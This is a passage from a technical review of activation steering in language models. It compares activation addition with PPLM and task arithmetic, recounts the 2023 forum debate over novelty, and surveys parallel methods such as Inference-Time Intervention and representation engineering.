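Showing that the model uses a direction is harder still. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector with a direct edit to the small subspace that the model uses to track a changing state. Steering produced the intended next state on 64.3 per cent of held-out examples, compared with 80 per cent for the direct edit. But the two edits pointed in quite different directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.254. The steering edit was more than twice as large as the direct edit, and at most 13.4 per cent of its squared length lay in the subspace.

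Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the added vector, but they might normally rely on a different direction. This weakens Turner and colleagues' argument that successful steering shows the model using the information in a direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many clearly different vectors had the same effect on behaviour, for five traits in two models. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how the model represents cheerfulness, but not for a user who only wants more cheerful text.

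### Is averaging the same as one gradient step?

One objection to describing the 2023 method as free of optimisation is that subtracting one average from another is itself a gradient step. For a simple probe, this is true. Take N activations h_i with labels y_i, where 1 means that the text has the property and 0 means that it doesn't. A logistic probe predicts

p_i = σ(w·h_i + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

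Training minimises the average of −log p_i over the examples labelled 1 and −log(1 − p_i) over those labelled 0. The step that reduces this loss fastest moves w along

(1/N) Σ (y_i − p_i) h_i

If training starts with w and b at zero, every p_i is 1/2. The examples with the property then have a factor of +1/2, and the others have −1/2. With equal numbers of each, the sum is

¼ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups. The first step is therefore proportional to the mean difference. A single contrast pair is the case N = 2, so at each position the activation-addition vector points in the same direction as the first step of a probe trained on two examples.

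If the groups are unbalanced, with 80 examples that have the property and 20 that don't, the first step is 0.4μ₊ − 0.1μ₋, which keeps much of what the groups share. Setting b beforehand so that every p_i is 0.8 cancels the shared part and gives 0.16(μ₊ − μ₋). After the first step, examples that the probe already classifies confidently count for less, and w usually turns away from the mean difference.

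So far the gradient has been that of the probe's loss with respect to its weights, whereas PPLM uses the gradient of a score with respect to the activations. For a probe that reads h directly, the two are connected, because the gradient of log p with respect to h is

(1 − p) w

The gradient of a linear probe with respect to the activations always points along the probe's weight vector w, so recomputing it for every token would change only the size of the edit. PPLM with a linear probe at the injection layer would therefore come close to adding a fixed vector. If the probe had taken only one training step, that vector would be the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

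*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a similar match that doesn't require training a probe. If activations follow a suitable distribution, adding the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋ moves them along the gradient of log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probability densities of the two groups. For example, if both groups are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction, the gradient is (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ² at every point.

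### How later layers break the match

PPLM's attribute models score the output of GPT-2, after all the later layers have run. By the chain rule, the gradient of such a score is

∇_h s = J(h)ᵀ ∇_o s

where o is the output vector and J(h), called the Jacobian, is a table of how much each entry of o changes with each entry of h. The layers after the injection layer determine J. If someone replaced all of them, the difference between the two prompts' activations at the injection layer would stay the same, but the gradient would change. An average taken at one layer contains no information about what later layers do with it.

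The mean difference and the gradient can point in very different directions. Suppose h has two entries and averages (3, 1) over texts with the wanted property and (0, 0) over the others. Suppose also that the later layers ignore the first entry, so that the score is s = h₂. The mean difference is then (3, 1) and the gradient is (0, 1), about 72 degrees apart. Adding the mean difference raises the score by 1. An edit of the same length along the gradient would raise it by about 3.2 and leave the first entry unchanged.

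The mean difference still pushes the score the right way. If the later layers are linear, so that s = g·h plus a constant, adding μ₊ − μ₋ to h raises s by g·μ₊ − g·μ₋, which is the average gap in score between the two groups. Any contrast whose positive examples score higher on average will therefore give a vector that raises the score on every input. This may be the best simple explanation of why such a crude method can succeed.

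Transformers aren't linear, however, and the right edit can depend on the context. Making a restaurant review more positive means making "good" more likely after "The service was" but less likely after "The service was not". A constant bonus for "good" at the output can't do both, but a vector added in a middle layer can if the later layers combine it correctly with "not". PPLM computes its gradient through those layers at every token, whereas activation addition adds a fixed vector and depends on those layers to adapt its effect to the context.

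### Testing a fixed direction across contexts

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how much the best direction changes from one context to another. Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and defined each concept by tokens that appeared only in texts expressing it. For each context, they used the Jacobian to calculate the direction that best promoted those tokens. In early layers, the best directions for one concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles. They were more similar in later layers, but for most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. When Shafran and Geva used one context's best direction in another, it kept less than 10 per cent of its alignment with the concept in early layers and at most 40 per cent in later ones.

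This is strong evidence against a concept having one best direction everywhere, but weaker evidence against fixed vectors, which only need to have a consistent effect. If many directions all have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.45 with each of them. A fixed vector near that average could help in every context, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them.

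To test actual steering, Shafran and Geva added mean-difference vectors to the models' activations on 16,000 passages of web text. They related the effect to three quantities:

- Capacity is how strongly the output responds to movement along the vector.
- Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for raising the concept's probability.
- Alignment is how well the output's response matches the concept.

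Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the vector suppress its own concept.

How much a model responds to steering depends on the context, not the vector. While the text was still fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 per cent, and random vectors behaved in much the same way. Some failures of fixed vectors therefore come from the context, and a gradient method that recomputes δ wouldn't fix them.

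The mean difference also had 26.4 per cent more capacity than the direction of a trained probe when the vectors were of equal length. Shafran and Geva then used gradients to restrict the probes to directions the output was sensitive to. This improved the probes' median steering score by between 17 per cent (Llama) and 118 per cent (Gemma), but often only made them as good as the mean difference. An average can evidently capture much of what the gradients added, at least when it covers many examples. The experiment didn't test vectors from a single pair of prompts.

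With many examples, researchers can also predict whether steering will work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the resulting vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line approximates the behaviour poorly. Activation addition uses only one pair, so it can't check whether differences from several pairs point in similar directions.

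Even a good direction works only over a limited range of strengths. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, a 2026 study of counting errors in models that process images and text, found that adding a probe's direction improved counting at low strengths and harmed it at high ones. This would be expected if the approximation s(h) + g(h)·δ holds only near the original activations. PPLM reduces this problem by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each, whereas activation addition takes one large step.

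Some newer methods make the edit depend on the input again. *MetaSteer* (2026) argues that no single vector can suit every context if a concept's representation varies with the input, so it learns a context-dependent edit. This restores some of the gradient's ability to adapt to the input, but it again requires training, which activation addition avoided.

### Comparing the costs

A rough count of passes through the model shows how much computation the fixed vector saves. The count assumes that each text has 100 new tokens, a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, and each short steering prompt counts as one pass. PPLM then needs seven passes per token with three updates and 21 with ten.

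| | Passes for 1 text | Passes for 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 100 | 100,000 |
| PPLM, topic (three updates) | 700 | 700,000 |
| PPLM, sentiment (ten updates) | 2,100 | 2,100,000 |
| Activation addition | 102 | 100,002 |

The count probably understates how much PPLM slows generation, since a backward pass often takes longer than a forward one. Krause and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 52 times, well above 21. Activation addition also needs no extra memory during generation except to store a small vector, so it runs on any machine that can run the model and expose its activations.

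Turner's team measured the overhead on models of different sizes, using batches of 32 random sequences of 64 tokens. They compared the time for a forward pass with and without an addition at layer 6, averaging over 100 repeats, and defined the overhead as

t_steered / t_normal − 1

The overhead of steering became smaller as the models grew, as expected, because adding a vector takes one operation per entry while the rest of the forward pass uses every weight. In GPT-2-XL, that is 1,600 additions per position against roughly 1.5 billion multiplications, so most of the measured overhead must come from the software and from running the steering prompts.

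The table leaves out the search for a good layer and coefficient. If a user tries ten layers and five coefficients, with three 40-token samples for each combination, the search takes about 6,000 passes, slightly fewer than PPLM needs for three sentiment texts. Someone also has to read the 150 samples or find an automatic way to score them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that having to choose these settings makes their method less user-friendly than prompting, but they found that good settings often carry over from one use to another.

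### What the gradient had provided

PPLM has an explicit objective, the score its attribute model gives every text. The program can use this score to choose the best of several samples or to steer less where a topic word would fit badly. Activation addition has no such score. It adds the same vector whether the prompt is hostile or already affectionate, and has no way to measure when the text has enough of the desired attribute.

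Activation addition also lacks an equivalent of PPLM's two safeguards for fluency, so if the text degrades, the user can only lower the coefficient or try another layer. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT's continuations of negative film reviews towards positive sentiment, perplexity rose from 9.38 to 20.95. When they steered in the opposite direction, it rose from 8.95 to 24.2. PPLM also lost fluency when it steered sentiment, despite its safeguards.

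PPLM needs its safeguards partly because an unchecked search for a high score can exploit the attribute model. Computing a vector from a contrast pair involves no such search and no attribute model, so it avoids this problem. The vector can still damage the text if it is too large or points in an unhelpful direction.

Finally, a small enough step along a nonzero gradient always raises the score, even if the score is a poor measure of what the user wants. Adding the difference between two prompts' activations isn't guaranteed to have the intended effect. It may do nothing, change something else or have the opposite effect, and the user has to run the model to find out.

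## How the GPT-2 results were received and the dispute over novelty

The first readers of the GPT-2 results disagreed about whether replacing the gradient with a fixed vector was a major advance or a small variation on known methods. Turner's team published the results in May 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users take a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. They also posted them on its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which covers technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend). The post has a score of 439, which reflects readers' votes, and 98 comments, according to co-author Lisa Thiergart's LessWrong profile. The announcement of the later paper has a score of 105 and three comments, so most of the public argument came before the paper.

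### Praise and its limits

Thomas Kwa gave the strongest praise, calling the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. He said it lowered his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by around 1 per cent. He argued that people could already get GPT-4 to answer only in words beginning with Q, but nobody knew how the model did this internally. He knew of no other work that promised such fine control over a model's internals.

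On 25 May, Kwa qualified his praise. He now thought reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model against a reward based on people's ratings, was more impressive for what it could get systems to do. He still believed editing activations had opened up more promising directions.

LessWrong's moderators also curated the post, recommending it to the whole site. The moderator who announced this found the idea promising but was very unsure how useful it would be.

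The team had set up prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price estimates its probability. One reader welcomed them as a way to record in advance whether a result was obvious. A market on how the method would work in larger models was still open after publication, but it attracted so little play money that one commenter asked for more and another added 1,000 units. Prices in a market with so little money are weak evidence of what informed people expected.

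Some readers tried the method themselves. One got it running on Llama-7B, where "Love" minus "Hate" worked but a contrast between Rome and Paris did not. The team said that activation additions worked about as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from Llama, as on GPT-2-XL, and that GPT-J was harder to steer for some reason. Nobody gave scores for these trials, but the failure with Rome and Paris is consistent with the team's later test on Llama-1-13B, where the Eiffel Tower vector failed.

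Turner was less sure of the method than Kwa. He thought its promise could lie anywhere between "superficial stylistic edits" and an easy way to switch a model's priorities on and off while it runs, and said he didn't know which was closer. The team's later experiments on language models measured topic, toxicity, sentiment and general knowledge, so they barely tested whether the method could switch priorities.

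### Task arithmetic

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who commented as Dan H, complained that the team had not compared their method thoroughly enough with earlier research. He was partly mistaken, because the literature review cited 14 papers, some of them in footnotes, but a formatting break made it seem to end after two. He was right, however, that *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which Ilharco and colleagues had released in December 2022, received only one sentence in a footnote.

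Task arithmetic adds and subtracts differences between weights. Let θ₀ be the list of all the weights in a model, and θ₁ the list after fine-tuning on some task. The task vector and the edited model are

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

θ_new = θ₀ + λτ

where λ sets the strength. A positive λ adds the effect of the fine-tuning, and a negative one reverses it. Task vectors from different tasks can also be added together.

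Ilharco and colleagues used a negative λ to make GPT-2-large less toxic. They fine-tuned the model on toxic online comments, which made it much more toxic, and then subtracted the task vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. When they fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments instead, 1.8 per cent of its outputs were toxic. Turner suggested that the same method might work for honesty. Fine-tuning a model to be less honest and then subtracting the change might achieve more than fine-tuning it for honesty directly.

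Both methods subtract one set of numbers from another, scale the difference and add it to a model, one to its weights and the other to its activations. Hendrycks asked whether that choice mattered much. If it didn't, he wondered what this implied about the forum's ability to notice progress that nobody had posted there, since Kwa had given his highest praise to an idea that resembled an already published one.

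Turner replied that the two methods were very different, mainly because activation addition, unlike task arithmetic, requires no fine-tuning. He already knew of task arithmetic and had acknowledged it in March, when he wrote about the maze network and described it as a "dual" version of his technique.

Another participant put this in terms of size and computation. A task vector for GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion entries, one for each weight, and computing it takes many backward passes over a training set. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector is non-zero at only two token positions, so it has at most 3,200 non-zero entries, and computing it takes two short forward passes.

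Hendrycks accepted that the new method was more efficient but asked whether it performed worse. The participant agreed that a reviewer could reasonably request a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxicity.

They also argued about priority. The participant pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, two months before the paper by Ilharco and colleagues. Hendrycks answered that researchers normally date an idea by its first full-length paper, because otherwise everyone would rush out fragments before doing careful work. By that convention, activation addition dates from August 2023, not from the May post.

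### A broader objection

A second critic argued that the method was a new combination of familiar parts. To control a model while it runs, one has to find a direction, by learning it or by averaging, and can then edit the weights or activations of a language or image model. The critic considered the alternatives at each step variations on the same idea, and concluded that the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a use they cared about. The critic therefore thought that calling activation additions "a new way of interacting" with language models could mislead readers, and gave Kwa's reaction as an example.

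The critic also said the post was far more thorough than most on the site and the team had cited work in most of these areas. Turner thanked the critic and expected the comment to improve the paper, but he put off answering the individual points.

The critic said that simple averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent. That is true for a simple linear probe, but not for the gradients in *Plug and Play Language Models* or the optimised vectors of Subramani and colleagues. Shafran and Geva later found that, for many concepts, an averaged direction can steer as well as a learned one. But the team had claimed an advantage in finding the direction, stressing that a user could try a new idea much faster, and the critic's premise doesn't affect that claim.

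**Weights and activations.** The critic's second premise was that an idea that works on weights usually works on activations too, and the reverse. The comment gave no examples, and the mathematics supports it only in part. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b. Task arithmetic changes its output by

λ(ΔW x + Δb)

where ΔW and Δb are the parts of the task vector that belong to this layer. Adding a steering vector v to the output at every position changes it by cv. The steering vector is thus a weight edit in which ΔW is zero and Δb does all the work.

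The two methods overlap, but neither is a special case of the other. A change in W affects different inputs differently, so adding a fixed vector can't always reproduce it. If λ is 1, Δb is zero, and ΔW has 2 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the output changes by (2, 0) for the input (1, 0) and by (0, −2) for the input (0, 1). No single fixed vector can produce both changes. Activation addition also usually edits only the first few positions of a prompt, while a constant term in the weights acts on all of them.

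Kwa preferred activations because he expected the consequences of a future model's reasoning to be far removed from its weights. Hendrycks wanted both kinds of method. He replied that self-deception might sometimes be easier to find in the weights, since the weights are present even when the behaviour is inactive. Neither had experiments to support his view.

Researchers have since tended to keep the two apart. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) contrast directly manipulating a model's internal representations with changing its inputs or fine-tuning it. This classification is useful for organising a survey, but we can't infer from it whether the two kinds of edit produce different behaviour.

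The third premise is correct about the arithmetic. Researchers had used it on images of faces since 2015, and the team had cited that work. Hendrycks had seen quite a few papers on it in the previous year and suspected that many forum readers were seeing it for the first time. This probably explains much of the difference between his reaction and Kwa's.

The premise is less convincing as evidence that the GPT-2 results were predictable. In March 2023, Turner knew about the maze vectors and some of the related work but was still far from certain that the method would work on language models. The failures with French and with conditional instructions also show that success on images doesn't guarantee success on text.

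The critic would have been surprised if nobody researching controlled text generation had tried modifying activations. Dathathri and colleagues had in fact done so in 2019, in *Plug and Play Language Models*. In May 2023, Turner counted only two papers that had steered language models by adding activation vectors, one from 2022 and one from 2023, which did not include the 2019 paper.

### Was it the first method without optimisation?

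In their post, the team credited earlier work on adding vectors and claimed only to be the first to do so without optimisation. Some of their critics thought they had claimed more.

Even this narrower claim is open to challenge. A reader pointed out that in 2022 Geva and colleagues had found directions in GPT-2 without gradient descent. They picked ten neurons by hand and clamped them. Suau and colleagues had also chosen their units without gradients.

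Clamping those ten neurons comes close to adding a fixed vector, so the difference between the two methods does little to support the claim of novelty. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Turner's team were the first to steer a language model by subtracting its activations on one prompt from those on another and adding the result to its residual stream. Even that claim depends partly on what other groups were doing in 2023.

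### From the post to the paper

People in a DeepMind reading group discussed the post in 2023 and were puzzled that no paper existed. Turner's team replied that Gavin Leech was helping them turn the results into a conference paper. The paper was based on David Udell's text for the forum post. Leech did the technical writing, and Monte MacDiarmid ran additional experiments.

Turner and colleagues released the preprint *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* in August 2023. In the abstract, they made the narrower claim to novelty by contrasting their method with past work that had learned its steering vectors.

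They later expanded the paper, retitled it *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* and submitted it to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Leech's website has a copy of this version titled *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). His page also has an older abstract, which describes the method as the "first?" alignment method that needs neither training data nor gradient descent. The question mark is Leech's, and it is justified because prompting a model also needs neither.

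The claims became more modest between the two abstracts. In the older one, Turner and colleagues claimed control "without damaging the model's performance". In the ICLR version, they wrote that the method sometimes preserves performance on unrelated tasks, and that it does not match the best existing methods.

The ICLR version also addresses some of the criticism from the forum. It describes *Plug and Play Language Models* as an early antecedent. Its table of methods lists task arithmetic as editing weights using differences after fine-tuning, and activation addition as editing activations using differences between prompt pairs. This table partly provides the clearer conceptual comparison Hendrycks had asked for.

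### The comparisons that readers asked for

Hendrycks and others had also asked for experiments comparing activation steering with task vectors, and the second critic wanted evidence that averaging differs in practice from fine-tuning. Another reader wondered whether subtracting a "violence" vector could do better than a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had used fine-tuning and adversarial training to stop a model from describing injuries. The team had tried a pair of prompts about people getting hurt, but produced only a few odd samples, so it was not a serious test of this.

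The ICLR version has much broader benchmarks than the forum post. Turner and colleagues steered a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights using "Love" minus "Hate" at layer 6, with a coefficient of 3. They measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and on posts from /pol/, a message board known for hateful content, and also tried to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. They compared their method with others, including FUDGE, PREADD and Language Model Arithmetic (LMA), which combines the outputs of several models or prompts.

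| Method | Toxicity score, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity score, /pol/ | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 0.323 | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 0.305 | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Prompting | not given | not given | 26.5% | 24.6% |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 0.269 | 36.7% | 30.2% |
| PREADD | 0.099 | 0.234 | 42.0% | 33.9% |
| LMA with a classifier | 0.090 | 0.205 | 47.1% | 45.9% |

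Activation addition clearly beat prompting and slightly beat FUDGE on sentiment. It reduced the toxicity score by about 20 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts, close to most competing methods, but by only about 6 per cent on /pol/, compared with 37 per cent for the best method.

The loss of fluency is a bigger problem. Activation addition raised perplexity from 19.3 to 48.0 on /pol/ and from 17.2 to 29.2 when turning positive reviews negative, while the best method left it roughly unchanged in both cases. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method at first seemed the best available for reducing toxicity, but that this result did not hold with stronger competitors and a second dataset.

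A new test of topic steering also gave weaker results than the wedding experiment. Turner and colleagues generated 1,000 texts for each of several single-token steering prompts and had a language model judge whether each text was about the intended topic. With a coefficient of 2, steering raised relevance by 5 to 25 per cent. The earlier figure of over 90 per cent for weddings included any text that contained a wedding word, which is a much easier standard.

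None of these benchmarks includes task arithmetic, so they don't resolve Hendrycks's question about performance. The published toxicity results don't resolve it either, because Ilharco and colleagues reported the share of toxic outputs from GPT-2-large, while Turner and colleagues reported average toxicity scores from a newer and much larger model. A fair test would apply both methods to the same model and prompts, tune each equally carefully, and report toxicity, fluency and the compute needed to find each vector.

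Other steering research, like that of Turner's team, also lacked direct comparisons. As late as January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues wrote in *AXBENCH* that no benchmark allowed researchers to compare the various proposals for steering through a model's representations, and they built one.

### Turner's complaint about credit

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly offered "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chat model that kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner responded by claiming credit for his January 2023 forecast, which he had made after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes. He also complained that other researchers cited and credited the maze and GPT-2 papers too rarely, given how much the field had grown.

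The forecast was good for its time, though Turner's description of himself as "extremely prescient" is generous, since he had briefly thought in March that the technique would probably fail on language models. Golden Gate Claude also only partly confirms the forecast. Anthropic steered it along a direction found by training a separate network on the model's activations, so it is stronger evidence for his belief that editing activations would matter than for the optimisation-free way of finding a direction.

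His complaint about citations is harder to assess, because he gave no counts and named no papers that should have cited the work. The case for citing it is strongest for papers that take the difference between activations on contrasting prompts and add it to a language model's activations. The case is weaker for papers that learn their directions, because that idea can be traced to Subramani and colleagues or to *Plug and Play Language Models*.

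## Groups that reached similar methods in 2023

In 2023, at least six groups besides Turner's took vectors from a language model's activations and put them back into the model to change its output. Some cited his team's work, and others gave no sign of knowing about it. Turner's complaint about missing citations is most justified against researchers who had learned from that work.

### Tests of independence

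A group discovers a method independently if it would have found the method without another group's work. Nobody can observe this directly, so the evidence has to come from dates, citations and connections between the groups.

A group can't have borrowed from work that wasn't yet public unless it saw a draft, but a later publication date doesn't prove that it borrowed.

The citations in a paper's first version are the best guide to what influenced it, because authors often add references later when reviewers ask for them. But even the first version may leave out a work that influenced the authors, or cite one they found after finishing their experiments.

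Groups that share people, such as co-authors, are more likely to have borrowed from each other. Groups may also reach similar methods without any contact because they started from the same earlier papers.

Parallel work on a related question and direct extensions can both look like independent discovery. In parallel work, a group uses a similar operation for a different purpose, such as finding out how a model recalls a capital city. In a direct extension, a group modifies an existing method and usually says so.

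### The order of events

In May 2023, the same month as the GPT-2 post, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick described a vector that turns the name of a country into the name of its capital (*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*). In June, Li, Patel and colleagues steered a model towards truthful answers (*Inference-Time Intervention*).

Three more papers came out in October. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, steered models towards honesty and other broad properties. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted vectors that make a model perform a task. Liu and co-authors, a different team from the one that wrote DExperts, introduced in-context vectors in November. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation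 Addition* (2023) and *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), both extensions, appeared in December.

| First release | Work | Where the vector came from |
|---|---|---|
| March | Turner's team, maze network | Two mazes that differ in one respect |
| April | Hernandez and colleagues, REMEDI | A short description, put through a trained matrix |
| May | Turner's team, GPT-2 post | Two prompts |
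| May | Merullo and colleagues | One feed-forward output from one prompt |
| June | Li and colleagues | True and false answers to questions |
| August | Turner and colleagues, preprint | Two prompts |
| October | Zou and colleagues | Pairs of prompts or texts |
| October | Todd and colleagues | Attention-head outputs on prompts with worked examples |
| October | Hendel and colleagues | The last token's activations on prompts with worked examples |
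| November | Liu and co-authors | A few worked examples |
| December | *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* | Hundreds of contrast pairs |
| December | *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* | Texts with the wanted property, minus a general average |

### From a country to its capital

Merullo and colleagues studied how a model answers "What is the capital of Poland?" after seeing one worked example. They applied GPT-2-medium's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see which word the model would have predicted there. From layer 15 to layer 18, the top word was "Poland". From layer 19 on, it was "Warsaw". The change came from layer 19's feed-forward network, so they recorded that network's output and called it o_city.

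They then put this vector into unrelated runs. They replaced the layer's usual x + FFN(x), where x is the stream after attention, with

x′ = x + o_city

This adds a fixed vector to the residual stream but also removes what the feed-forward part would have contributed. The method worked well only when it replaced the feed-forward outputs of all layers from 18 to 23.

The test prompts repeated a meaningless pattern such as "table mug free China" and stopped just before "China" was due to appear again, so the model would normally write "China" next. Nothing in the prompts suggested capital cities. With o_city, "Beijing" became the most likely next word.

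Across all countries and territories, the correct capital became the top prediction in 21.3 per cent of cases. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5 per cent of cases and one for the past tense in 7.8 per cent. Merullo and colleagues also report that the correct capital rose from about tenth place to about third, but they averaged the reciprocals of the ranks, which gives first places a lot of weight. First places contribute 0.213 to the average of about 0.33, so the remaining cases average about 0.15, which corresponds to sixth or seventh place. In about 37 per cent of cases the vector had no real effect, and some answers were wrong, such as Vienna for the capital of Armenia.

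Merullo and colleagues didn't use subtraction to get o_city, whereas Turner's team did to get their vectors. Merullo's team also had a different purpose, which was to explain how models recall facts. In a related experiment, they removed feed-forward parts from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Removing 24 of these parts cut accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1 per cent, when the model had to capitalise a colour that the prompt gave only in lower case. Accuracy fell by only 17 points when the model could copy the colour unchanged.

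The paper's first version cites the word arithmetic of Mikolov and colleagues and the task arithmetic of Ilharco and colleagues, but not Subramani's steering vectors or Turner's posts. It came out in the same month as the GPT-2 results and shares no authors with them. The work was almost certainly independent, but it addresses a related question rather than the same one, and it mentions controlling models mainly as a future use.

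### Inference-Time Intervention

Kenneth Li, who had led the original work on Othello-GPT, and his colleagues developed a method for controlling a model's output. His co-author Martin Wattenberg also worked with Nanda on the linear directions that represent the board in Othello-GPT. They studied LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights that often repeated common misconceptions. They reported that probes distinguished true from false answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model produced true ones, though a probe that guesses is already right half the time.

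They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that its developers wrote to provoke misconceptions. Pairing each question with its true and false sample answers gave 5,918 examples. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on each question and answer, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3 per cent on held-out examples, while many were no better than chance.
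3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, use the mean difference between true and false answers as the direction θ, and measure the standard deviation σ of the outputs along it.
5. While the model generates an answer, shift each chosen head's output a at every new token:

a′ = a + ασθ

The coefficient α was usually 15. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix before it enters the residual stream, so the shifts in one layer add up to a constant vector in the stream. Inference-Time Intervention therefore also adds fixed vectors to the residual stream, at several layers and at every generated token.

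Li and colleagues compared this direction with others. They scored each by multiplying the share of answers that were true by the share that were informative. The score was 30.5 per cent without steering, 31.2 with random directions, 34.8 with the probes' own weights and 42.3 with the mean difference. The probes were still useful for choosing heads.

The main comparison used only 5 per cent of the questions to find the directions, so that other methods could use the same data. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models scored the answers.

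| Method | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Example answers and intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

The model gave many more true answers, but part of the gain came from refusing to answer, since "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The share of answers that were informative, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers, fell from about 97 to 89 per cent. When asked which is the only company that "lets you save money and live better", LLaMA named AAA before the intervention and answered "I have no comment" after it. With stronger steering, the model declined more questions, and beyond a certain point the combined score fell.

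Putting example answers in the prompt produced higher scores than the intervention. The intervention had almost no effect on LLaMA in the multiple-choice test, which compares the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers. It did better on versions of LLaMA that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca's combined score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent, with little loss of informativeness. Vicuna's rose from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent.

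The method transferred to other questions to some extent. Without new tuning, it raised multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on TriviaQA.

In their August preprint, Turner and colleagues wrote that Li and colleagues had "independently developed a similar method", Inference-Time Intervention. However, the first version of the Inference-Time Intervention paper cites Turner and colleagues' May post, alongside the work of Subramani and colleagues, as evidence that steering vectors can change the style of a text. Li and colleagues therefore knew about the GPT-2 results by the time they released their own.

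Even so, the group probably came up with the idea independently. The post had appeared only a month earlier, and the paper's use of labelled answers, probes and selected heads doesn't come from it. Kenneth Li had been editing activations since 2022, and the paper describes its method as part of a line of work going back to *Plug and Play Language Models*. Turner and colleagues also had more to gain from claiming priority than from accepting that the other group had worked independently, although they couldn't know for certain what had influenced it.

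The acknowledgements suggest that the groups had one contact in common, Nanda. Li and colleagues thank him for discussions, and Turner and colleagues refer readers to work by Bloom and Nanda on storing activations. If Nanda did encourage the group to try simple addition, his Othello-GPT result gave him enough reason to.

### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues proposed a broader programme of reading properties from a model's activations and then controlling them. To find a direction for honesty, they gave a chat model the same true statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at each token of the response and took the difference within each pair.

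They then applied principal component analysis to these differences and used the first component as the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. Before the analysis, they reversed the sign of every other difference, presumably because principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average. Suppose there are four differences, with honesty as the first entry:

(3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, −1)

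Their average is (3, 0). Once this is subtracted, only the second entry varies, so the analysis would return (0, 1) and miss honesty altogether. Reversing the second and fourth differences gives

(3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1), (−3, 1)

The average is now zero, and most of the variation is along (1, 0), the honesty direction. The mean of the original differences points the same way without this step. Principal component analysis also doesn't determine which end of the direction is honest, so Zou and colleagues needed a few labelled examples to set the sign in their tests on TruthfulQA.

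They compared several control methods on the hardest multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, using two sizes of Llama 2-Chat. The contrasting instructions were to answer truthfully or untruthfully.

| Method | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
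| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

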